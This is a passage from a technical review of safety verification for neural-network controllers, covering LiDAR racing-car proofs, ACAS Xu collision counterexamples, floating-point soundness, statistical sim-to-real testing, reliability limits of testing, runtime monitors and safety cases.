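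The researchers used Verisig, a verifier for closed loops that encloses every state the car can reach. They split the starting strip into pieces a few millimetres wide to keep the enclosures tight. The network took up only about 10% of the verification time. The LiDAR model was harder, because a small uncertainty in the car's position can make it unclear which wall a ray hits, and Verisig has to follow each possibility separately. The largest controller it could handle used 41 rays, and verification still did not finish within 24 hours for 2 of 100 pieces. Verisig failed at 61 rays, while a full scan has 1,081.

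For the physical tests, Ivanov and colleagues used twelve controllers that each took 21 LiDAR rays as input, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. The real corridor had the same dimensions as the model but also contained reflective surfaces. When such a surface deflects a ray, the LiDAR reads as if there were no obstacle in that direction. Each controller drove ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 30-centimetre clearance in the proof.

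| Algorithm | Neurons per layer | Controller | Proof completed | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | No | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | No | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | No | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
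| TD3 | 64 | 1 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | Yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | No (tool crashed) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In total, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the surfaces covered and 76 of 120 with them exposed. Deflected rays also caused the crashes in the covered corridor, because the researchers could not eliminate every reflection.

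Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the LiDAR model is accurate, but the counts give little support for this. With the surfaces covered, the seven controllers with a completed proof were safe in 91% of runs, and the five without one in 90%. With the surfaces exposed, the figures were 67% and 58%, and one controller with a completed proof crashed every time. A failed proof attempt does not show that a controller is unsafe, so the two groups may have been about equally safe.

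The effort a proof required was more informative. Verisig completed the five TD3 proofs with pieces 5 millimetres wide, and those controllers were safe in 45 of 50 exposed runs. The two DDPG proofs needed pieces 2 millimetres wide, and those controllers were safe in only 2 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. The pattern is not reliable, though, since three controllers without a proof were each safe in 8 or 9 of 10 runs.

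The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. Four controllers were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten exposed runs, and in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs, respectively. Even knowing the fault, the researchers could not train a network that coped with it.

### Learning the reflections from real runs

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 115 of these runs to improve the LiDAR model. They kept the geometric calculation and added a network that uses the car's position and heading to predict which rays a surface will deflect. The model sets those rays to the maximum range of 5 metres. A second network, a denoiser, is meant to restore the clean scan before it reaches the controller.

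With both networks in the loop, Verisig proved that one of the TD3 controllers takes the first turn safely from the same 20-centimetre strip. The proof required 8,236 pieces, each taking three hours on average.

The version of the reflection model used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans. The controller's steering on modelled and real scans was similar on average, but sometimes differed by the full steering range of 30 degrees. Without the denoiser, the verified controller was safe in 92% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones. One of the DDPG controllers was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 40% of real ones, so the model left out most of what made that controller crash.

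These comparisons are also somewhat optimistic, because Waite and colleagues trained the model on all 115 runs and kept none for testing. They left a hardware test of the newly verified system to future work. They describe all twelve original controllers as verified, but the 2019 results list completed proofs for only seven.

The new proof covers only one fitted pattern of reflections. Moving a metal cabinet in the corridor would make different rays disappear, and the proof would no longer apply to the building.

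### Collisions in the ACAS Xu closed loop

The early networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system used above as a benchmark for probability bounds, had flaws that better sensors would not have fixed. Many researchers had verified properties of a single network call, for example that the network outputs a turn advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft avoid each other when the networks issue a new advisory every second.

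The assumptions make the task as easy as possible for the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. Every encounter starts beyond the system's range of 18.5 kilometres.

Their method, quantised backward reachability, first rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one and does not need to analyse its layers. The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

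1. Divide all collision states into small sets, each with a possible last advisory. The first attempt had about 1.27 million of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is possible because the turn rate is constant within each second, which makes the equations of motion linear.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier states, and keep the cells where it gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
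4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, no path leads to that collision. If a cell lies beyond the system's range, there is a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

Bak and Tran then replay each path on the original system, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the path is a true counterexample. Otherwise, the search repeats on a finer grid.

The search usually found a true counterexample in under a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into danger, so it would have been safer without the system. A third may result from how the networks represent angles. As the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and the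 advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision.

For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 305 to 366 metres per second), the method proved safety after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers the system with the rounding step, so engineers would have to include that step in the real system for the proof to apply. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 700 metres per second cross the 300-metre danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

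Random simulation finds few of these cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, with starting conditions drawn uniformly, about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. A test of 3,000 such encounters would have a 97% chance of finding no collisions. In every collision that random simulation found, the aircraft carrying the system flew at 452 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

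The counterexamples show that the closed loop can have collisions even when the network satisfies the single-call properties that researchers had been proving. The networks were an early research prototype that compressed a large table of advisories by a factor of 1,000, so the counterexamples do not establish that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

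A proof can also fail because the deployed network computes slightly different numbers from the one in the proof. Verification usually concerns exact real-number arithmetic, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Double precision, the more accurate of the two common formats, can represent every whole number only up to 2^53. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore gives 2^53 again, and

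2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

if the computer works from left to right. If it subtracts first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

Every neuron adds up many products, so its output can depend on the order of addition. Software libraries set this order for speed, and it can vary with the chip and the number of inputs processed together, and sometimes from run to run.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. Some verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up so that their own rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. The researchers prove that these bounds contain the deployed network's output if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision as that network, but that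 otherwise the output can fall outside them.

They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of alpha-beta-CROWN, on networks they had built to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one precision and 0.1% at another. Every verifier wrongly approved some of these networks. This matters most when engineers rely on a verifier to check a network from a source they do not trust.

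Rounding can also affect networks that nobody built to exploit it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained classifiers to resist small changes to an image, but still found images that the classifiers got wrong after a complete verifier had declared those images safe. The images lay extremely close to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny numerical error can change the result. Such an error would hardly change a steering angle, but ACAS Xu picks the best of five scores, so its advisory can change when two scores are almost equal.

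There are several remedies:

- **Fixed-point arithmetic** represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided the total stays within range, and the verifier can bound the remaining rounding error.
- **A deterministic environment** always uses the same order, precision and rounding. The verifier can then follow exactly the same steps.
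- **A rounding margin** covers every order at a known precision. The error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × u × the sum of their absolute values, where u is the relative error of one operation. For a neuron that adds 50 products of size 1 in single precision, this is about 0.00015. Carrying the margin through all layers makes the bounds looser.
- **Running the network on every possible input**, as Bak and Tran do after rounding the state to a grid, includes its rounding errors automatically if the verifier uses the same arithmetic as the aircraft.

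Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, so they expect practical methods to need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network.

Engineers also often shrink a network after training, by removing connections or storing its parameters with fewer digits. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, point out that a guarantee for the original network does not apply to the shrunken one. They instead train and verify networks that are small from the start. The networks take up at most 7.5 kilobytes and run on a cheap microcontroller in at most 0.26 milliseconds.

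### Statistically verified policies on hardware

Testing a network by running it avoids some of the problems with exact arithmetic, but the result still depends on the simulator. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train control policies in simulation and accept one only if random test runs show, with 99% confidence, that it fails at most 1% of the time. By the zero-failure bound, this takes 459 runs without a failure. If the policy passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat the process. For a drone with 12 state variables, the final region had 224 times the volume of the region a linear model could certify.

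If a policy fails the test, the framework retrains it and tests again. As with the repeated controller updates described above, the error probabilities can add up, so the 99% confidence applies to a single test, not to the whole search.

Curcio and colleagues tested the final policies on a physical cart that balances a pole and on a drone in an indoor flight cage, both with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The policies completed every task. A linear controller proven stable for its linear model failed on the drone when the fan was on. But passing the statistical test did not guarantee success. One policy from the first training stage had passed it for the smaller starting region but could not stabilise the cart and pole, and two first-stage drone policies failed in a more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a large verified region indicates that a policy is ready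 for use.

The October study by Cao and colleagues, from the same group, casts doubt on that rule. It compared plain networks with "residual" policies, in which a network adds a correction to a fixed linear controller. For the drone at 50 commands per second, the residual policies passed verification at all five network sizes, and the plain networks passed at only three. The residual policies also had larger verified regions on average. But on the physical drone, the best residual policy crashed at both 50 and 100 commands per second, while the best plain policy completed the course.

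Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which they designed from an approximate model of the drone. In the manufacturer's detailed simulator, where the mismatch with that model was small, the residual policy did better than the plain one. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because they did not measure the mismatch on the physical drone.

Both studies added random noise during training and verification to allow for differences between simulation and reality. This noise was independent at every step and zero on average, so much of it cancels out. Over 100 steps, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1% average out to about 0.1%, whereas a motor that is always 1% too weak has an average error of 1%. A policy can therefore pass thousands of noisy simulations and still handle a small constant error badly. Neither study reports a failure rate on hardware, so the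 successful flights show that transfer is possible but not how often it fails.

A different design limits how much of the system has to be verified. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), Corsi, Kim and Fox use a large model to interpret images and instructions, and a small network with two layers of 32 neurons to choose the robot's movements. The small network receives LiDAR distances and a short list of bounded numbers from the large model. They verify only the small network, but for all values of those numbers within the bounds, so the large model's mistakes cannot invalidate the result.

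For a wheeled indoor robot, the verifier ε-ProVe certified that the network follows the collision rules in 77.1% of its input space. In the rest of that space, a shield checks each movement before the robot makes it and replaces unsafe ones. In 18 physical runs, the collision rate was 27.8% without the shield and zero with it, and the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs in both cases. Because there were only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

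The certificate allows up to 0.5% of the certified volume to violate the rules. The robot doesn't encounter all inputs equally often, so Corsi and colleagues multiply this share by the highest density of inputs relative to a uniform distribution. If some inputs are 100 times as common as they would be under that distribution, the bound on violations rises to 39% of steps. The guarantee also requires properly calibrated sensors. A reflective surface like those in the racing car's corridor could make both the network and the shield treat a wall as open space.

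*ROVER* (2025) reports a smaller test in which a TurtleBot3 reached its goal both before and after verification-guided retraining. The physical robot turned more often than the simulated one, even after retraining smoothed its path.

### Which failures could a larger credal set have covered?

A guarantee covers a failure if it remains true when the failure happens, for example because it allowed for that many crashes. The cases above differ in whether a larger set of distributions or models could have achieved this:

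| Failure | What was wrong | Could a larger set have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Racing cars crashed near reflective surfaces | Sensor model | Yes, if it included scans with missing rays |
| The residual policy crashed the drone | Dynamics, according to Cao and colleagues | Yes, if it included constant model errors |
| Early ACAS Xu networks passed single-call checks but had collisions | Property | No |
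| Deployed networks gave different outputs from verified ones | Arithmetic | Only if the rounding error has a useful limit |

For the racing car, the larger set would have led engineers to reject the controllers. The crash probability in the verified model was zero, so in a contaminated family like the one above, the upper probability of a crash is at most α, the share of runs in which the sensor can behave in any way. With the surfaces covered, the seven verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs, so an α of about 0.1 would have been roughly enough to account for the crashes. With the surfaces exposed, they crashed in 23 of 70, and α would have to be close to 1 for the controller that crashed every time. Engineers would also have rejected the controllers under a narrower set that allowed only five missing rays near the turn, since even the best of the four tested in simulation crashed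 in 17% of runs.

The drone's set of models would need to include errors that persist from step to step, which more samples of the same zero-mean noise would not have added. Error limits that depend on the state and command, such as simulation-gap functions, can cover persistent errors because they do not assume that errors cancel out. With such limits, the residual policy might have failed verification before it flew.

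The ACAS Xu proofs covered every input in a region, so they already held for every distribution on that region. They proved the wrong requirement, which a larger set of input distributions could not have fixed. If the requirement is to avoid collisions, the collision probability depends heavily on the distribution. At equal altitude, it is about one in 88,000 if encounters are uniformly distributed, and 1 if the distribution contains only a counterexample.

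Rounding errors can be treated as another uncertain part of the model. For an ordinary network, a small margin on each neuron may be enough. But rounding could completely change the output of a network built to exploit it, so verification would have to allow for any command at every step. Hardly any controller would pass, so it is more practical to specify the exact arithmetic in advance and verify the network as it will run.

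## Can data show that the assumed set of distributions is large enough?

A larger credal set could have covered the racing car's missing LiDAR rays and the drone's constant model errors, but only if engineers had known before the crashes how large to make it. Most of the methods above leave that choice to the user. Hashemi and colleagues describe the radius τ and the distance measure as user-specified parameters, and Dutta and colleagues allow any contaminated share α.

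The radius of the assumed set has to cover two gaps. The first is the chance difference between a finite sample and the distribution that produced it, which shrinks as engineers collect more data. The second is the difference between the distribution in testing and the one in use, which more test data neither reduces nor reveals.

### Conditions that no sample contains

Suppose one kind of glare occurs in 0.1% of runs, and the controller always fails when it does. The probability that this glare never occurs in 1,000 independent runs is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it never occurs, the data look the same as they would if the glare did not exist, so no statistical method can distinguish the two cases. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 runs.

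This limits what data can establish about a total variation distance. The bound on the failure rate in use is never below the allowance τ, so engineers can prove a permitted failure rate ε only if τ is smaller than ε. To show with 95% confidence that no unseen condition makes up more than τ of the runs in use, they need about 3/τ runs in use, which is more than 3/ε. If 3/ε runs in use had no failures, they would prove the permitted failure rate directly, without a credal set.

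A total variation allowance therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers can justify it without sampling, for example by a physical limit on how often a condition can occur. Even the 300,000 trajectories that Hashemi and colleagues used to check their radius could not rule out an unseen condition with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

### How much data a Wasserstein radius needs

Some distances cannot usefully compare a finite sample with a continuous distribution. The sample puts all its probability on n points, and a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero, so the total variation distance between the two is always 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, as *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out. Engineers can first divide the space into finitely many cells, as interval models do, or use the Wasserstein distance, which shrinks as the sample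 grows.

However, the required radius shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows. According to *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), a Wasserstein ball around the sample contains the true distribution with high probability if its radius is proportional to n^(−1/max(2, d)), where d is the number of dimensions. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) notes that this rate cannot be improved in general for three or more dimensions.

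A simple case shows why. Let the inputs be uniform over a cube with side 1, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any single input. To turn the true distribution into the sample, all the probability has to move to one of the n sample points. The region within r of a sample point is a box with volume (2r)^d, so n such boxes fill very little of a high-dimensional cube unless r is large. Even if the samples were perfectly spaced, the average distance to the nearest one would be at least

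½ × d/(d + 1) × n^(−1/d).

The table gives the number of samples at which this lower limit falls to 0.01, or 1% of each input's range:

| System | Dimensions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | 53,000 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 130 million |
| Drone | 12 | about 10^20 |
| Humanoid robot | 47 | more than 10^79 |

A radius of 0.01 is not especially small, because with a margin of 0.2 around the failure region, it adds 0.01/0.2, or 5 percentage points, to the bound on the failure rate.

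Assumptions about structure can reduce the number of samples needed. If the drone's 12 inputs are independent, engineers can estimate 12 separate one-dimensional distributions and combine them. For uniform inputs, about 140,000 samples, instead of 10^20, then bring the expected distance down to 0.01. But if the inputs depend on each other, as they do in a gust, the small radius is not valid.

Another approach requires only that the worst-case loss over the ball be at least as high as the true loss, which is enough for a guarantee about one loss even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits Jose Blanchet and colleagues with the first rule that chooses the radius on this basis and avoids the exponential growth. Conformal methods likewise need only thousands of runs because they bound a single score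 per run.

Researchers often choose the radius by cross-validation, picking the one that gives the best results on held-back data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) tested such methods on investment portfolios. The best radius shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the paper calls the dimension-dependent rate too pessimistic in practice. However, the held-back data come from the same distribution as the rest, so a radius chosen this way accounts for sampling error but not for a later shift in the distribution.

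### Failure rates too low to test

Even without distribution shift, testing cannot show that a system meets the failure rates some industries require. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours. Even this requirement allows a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

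By the 3/n bound, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10^−9 per hour takes about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour mission. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

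Starting from a prior belief instead of a confidence level hardly changes the result. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t hours without a failure should give the system even odds of lasting another t hours. This observer would therefore need to see 10^9 failure-free hours before giving even odds to another 10^9.

Butler and Finelli also considered shortening the test by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They fitted such a trend to data from a real program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures would show that it had not. Retraining a network raises the same problem, since it can change the output for every input.

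Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. If two controllers each fail in one run in 100,000, independent failures would coincide in one run in 10^10, and confirming that by experiment would again take billions of runs. Experiments with separately written programs found a much smaller benefit than independence would give, which Littlewood and Strigini attribute to some inputs being hard for every version.

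Running 10,000 copies of a simulator, each 1,000 times faster than real time, would produce the required 3 × 10^9 hours in about 12 days. But this only establishes the failure rate in the simulator. To transfer the result to reality with a total variation allowance, engineers would have to show that the simulator differs from reality in fewer than one hour in 10^9, and showing that by sampling would take at least 3 × 10^9 real hours.

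Road vehicles have a less demanding target. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death in 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour. To show that they do no worse, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 vehicles.

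By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had nearly reached the first of these distances, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. It does not publish a separate death rate, but its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance on the same kinds of streets. Three crashes give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. The rates of more common events can be estimated from fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

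These numbers are enough to conclusively compare Waymo with human drivers on crashes and serious injuries in the conditions Waymo has driven in. They provide little evidence about other roads, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The simple statistics also assume that the vehicle never changes, so after each software update engineers have to argue that the data from earlier miles still applies.

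### Adjusting the intervals during operation

Some methods adjust to errors as they occur and need no radius at all. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, which appeared above in connection with reweighting, does this for prediction intervals. Let ε be the target miss rate and ε_t the miss rate used to compute the interval at step t. After each step, the method sets

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − miss_t),

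where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small positive number. A miss lowers ε_t, which widens the next interval. Each success raises ε_t slightly and narrows it.

If ε_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. If it rises above one, the interval is empty and always misses. ε_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates shows that the average miss rate over T steps differs from ε by at most about 1/(γT). For γ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, this bound is one percentage point. The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about their distribution.

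The coverage guarantee applies only to the long-run average and does not bound the probability of a miss at the next step. A method that gave an infinite interval 95% of the time and an empty one otherwise would also satisfy it. After a sudden change, with ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, it can take six misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite, and an infinite interval leaves the controller with no action it can show to be safe. The method also requires the true outcome after each step, which a car that estimates its position from camera images usually cannot observe.

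### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an assumption behind the guarantee still holds. If the assumption fails, the monitor can stop the machine or hand control to a simpler backup. This would replace an unverifiable assumption about the future with a check on current conditions, but only if the monitor detects violations in time.

Some violations do not show up in the signal that the monitor checks. For example, a monitor that checked each LiDAR ray separately could not have detected the reflections in the racing car's corridor, but one that compared neighbouring rays might have.

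In the experiments with credal networks, the best AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.895. If the scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, an alarm that goes off for 5% of familiar images would catch about 55% of unfamiliar ones. At ten images per second, it would also give a false alarm about every two seconds. Limiting it to one false alarm per hour would reduce the detection rate to about 1%. Even if every image gave an independent chance of detection, the first correct alarm would then take about 8 seconds on average, in which time a car at 30 metres per second would travel about 250 metres.

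A monitor can instead count failures, but rare failures provide little information. If the failure rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, even the best sequential test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 7,700 runs on average to detect the change, including about 15 failures. Counting near misses can reveal a change much sooner. If their rate doubles from 5% to 10%, about 145 runs are enough. This helps only if the change that causes failures also causes near misses, which may not be true when a sensor suddenly stops working.

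### Testing a new controller on data from the old one

Engineers often want to replace a controller that already works safely in the field with one they have trained in simulation. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method called Dejavu that tests the new controller (the candidate) using only runs of the old one (the baseline) in the real environment (production). The candidate doesn't act in production until it has passed. Dejavu needs no assumption about how far the simulator is from reality, because the simulator only helps to produce the candidate.

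A controller counts as safe if its expected cost per run is at most a limit ℓ. Each step has a cost between 0 and a known maximum, for example 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit. Later steps count for less, and in the experiments each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before.

Importance weighting requires both controllers to choose their actions at random with known probabilities. Suppose that in some state the baseline brakes with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.6. If the baseline brakes, that step gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Otherwise it gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Each step's cost is then multiplied by the product of the weights up to that step. The average weighted cost over the baseline's runs equals the candidate's expected cost in production. The unknown dynamics cancel out because they are the same for both controllers.

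The weights can become very large. A hundred braking steps in a row would have a weight of 1.2^100, or about 80 million, and a few such runs would dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the cumulative weight, at about 2.7 in their experiments. During training, they also penalise candidates that differ too much from the baseline, which keeps most weights near 1.

**A bound that is valid at any time.** Engineers want to check the result after every batch of runs and stop as soon as it is good enough. With an ordinary confidence bound, repeated checking increases the chance of a false pass. Dejavu uses a betting argument instead. Rescale the weighted cost of each run to a number Y between 0 and 1, and bet against the claim that its average is at least m. Starting with a capital of 1, multiply it after each run by

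1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing Y. Let m = 0.1 and λ = 1, and suppose Y is either 0 or 1. The capital grows by 10% after each run with Y = 0 and falls by 90% after each run with Y = 1. If the true average is 0.1, the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, the capital in a fair or losing game ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. A capital of 20 therefore justifies rejecting the claim at 95% confidence, however often engineers have looked. In this example, it takes 32 runs with zero cost.

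Dejavu caps the total error probability of its repeated tests by dividing a fixed lifetime limit into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. If a candidate passes, the next test can also use the error probability of the test it passed. This is valid because a safe candidate has caused no error, and an unsafe one has already broken the lifetime guarantee. If a candidate does not pass, the next one can reuse the baseline's data, because Dejavu fixes the error probabilities for all of these tests before collecting any of that data. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller was meant to be at most 10%, including 2.5% for the chance that the first baseline was unsafe.

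Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that has to avoid hazardous areas, and a small grid world with icy tiles. The "production" environments were also simulators, made harder than the training simulator by settings such as motor strength and friction. Over 20 repetitions per task, Dejavu kept to its lifetime limit and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One of these, HCPI, an earlier test on production data, hardly improved on its first controller. A method that trained directly in production earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm the 10% figure, because even 20 without a violation leave an upper bound of 14% on the probability of a violation.

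The test needs a lot of data. For the running robot, the formulas in the paper imply that the first test takes at least 420 runs of 1,000 steps on average, even for a candidate with zero cost. A candidate with an expected cost of 4, below the limit of 5, would need at least 2,100 runs, but one test could add only 1,024, so many safe controllers would fail.

The proof also assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect, because capping a weight can only make the candidate look safer. Engineers can check this, since the average weight should be exactly 1. In the experiments it was lower. The last column shows how far the paper's bound would allow the cost to be underestimated if the average applied at every step:

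| Task | Cost limit | Average weight after capping | Possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Hazardous areas | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Icy tiles | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

The true error is probably much smaller, because the bound assumes the maximum cost at every step. But the formal guarantee does not cover these experiments, and the evidence that the deployed controllers were safe comes from separate test runs.

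Two more assumptions limit where engineers can use the method. They must not train or choose a candidate using the current baseline's production data or test results, although they would want to learn from a failed test. The baseline must also have some chance of taking any action the candidate might take. Most of the verified controllers above always give the same command in the same state, so their runs would provide no information about a candidate that acts differently.

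Like the PAC-Bayes bound, the guarantee covers only the average cost. A running robot that reached the largest possible cost, about 100, in 5% of runs and had zero cost in the rest would meet the limit of 5. The guarantee also requires independent runs in an unchanging environment, so a controller that passed on new tyres has no guarantee on worn ones. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics to future work. Engineers could test against a stricter limit of 4 and keep the remaining 1 for later drift, but because a run's cost can reach 100, this would cover a total variation shift of only 0.01, and they would still have to justify assuming that the drift stays within that radius.

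## What can a safety case rest on these guarantees?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. The developer writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor looks for faults in it. For an automated shuttle, the top claim might be that injuries per million kilometres stay below a stated limit. That claim depends on others about the brakes, the sensors, the controller and the maintenance plan, each of which needs its own evidence.

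The guarantees above could support the claim about the controller, but they bound the failure probability only if the true distribution and model lie in the assumed set. A safety case must give a bound that holds even if they don't.

### Doubt about the assumptions

Suppose a proof limits a controller's failure probability to 0.0001 per run if its assumptions hold, and engineers are 99% confident that they hold. The proof says nothing about the other 1%, in which the controller might always fail. The overall failure probability is therefore at most

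0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101.

Almost all of this result comes from doubt about the assumptions. A proof ten times as strong would lower it only to about 0.01001. To reach 0.001 with the original proof, the engineers would need to be about 99.91% confident in their assumptions. The airliner requirement of one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours would allow a doubt of less than one in a billion, which no expert judgement can support.

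*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, even when everyone acts in good faith.

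The same calculation can help engineers choose the size of a credal set. If a wider set raises the proven limit on failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 but also raises confidence in the assumptions from 99% to 99.9%, the overall bound falls from 0.0101 to 0.002. A backup system can also help. If it keeps the failure probability to 10% even when the assumptions are false, the original bound falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0011.

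A real safety case makes many assumptions, including ones about the sensors, the dynamics, the arithmetic and the specification. If five assumptions each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that small doubts can add up across a large argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend writing each doubt into the safety case as a "defeater", a reason why a claim might be false, and then resolving it or estimating how much it matters. They caution that the resulting probabilities mean little as absolute numbers and are better for comparing versions of an argument.

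### Learning from safe operation

The bound of 0.0101 applies before the controller has run. Strigini (2023) points out that a long record of safe operation shows a system cannot be very bad, even if the assumptions about it are false. If the controller always failed when the assumptions were false, the first run would reveal it. The worst remaining possibility is a controller that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough not to have failed yet. In the example, the bound for the next run falls to about 0.00014 after 100 runs without a failure, and to 0.000104 after 1,000.

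This improvement requires independent runs and a constant failure probability. If the assumptions hold all summer but fail in the first snow, the summer runs provide no protection. Similar runs can also make a test campaign look better than it is, because 1,000 runs on the same quiet road may test little more than one run.

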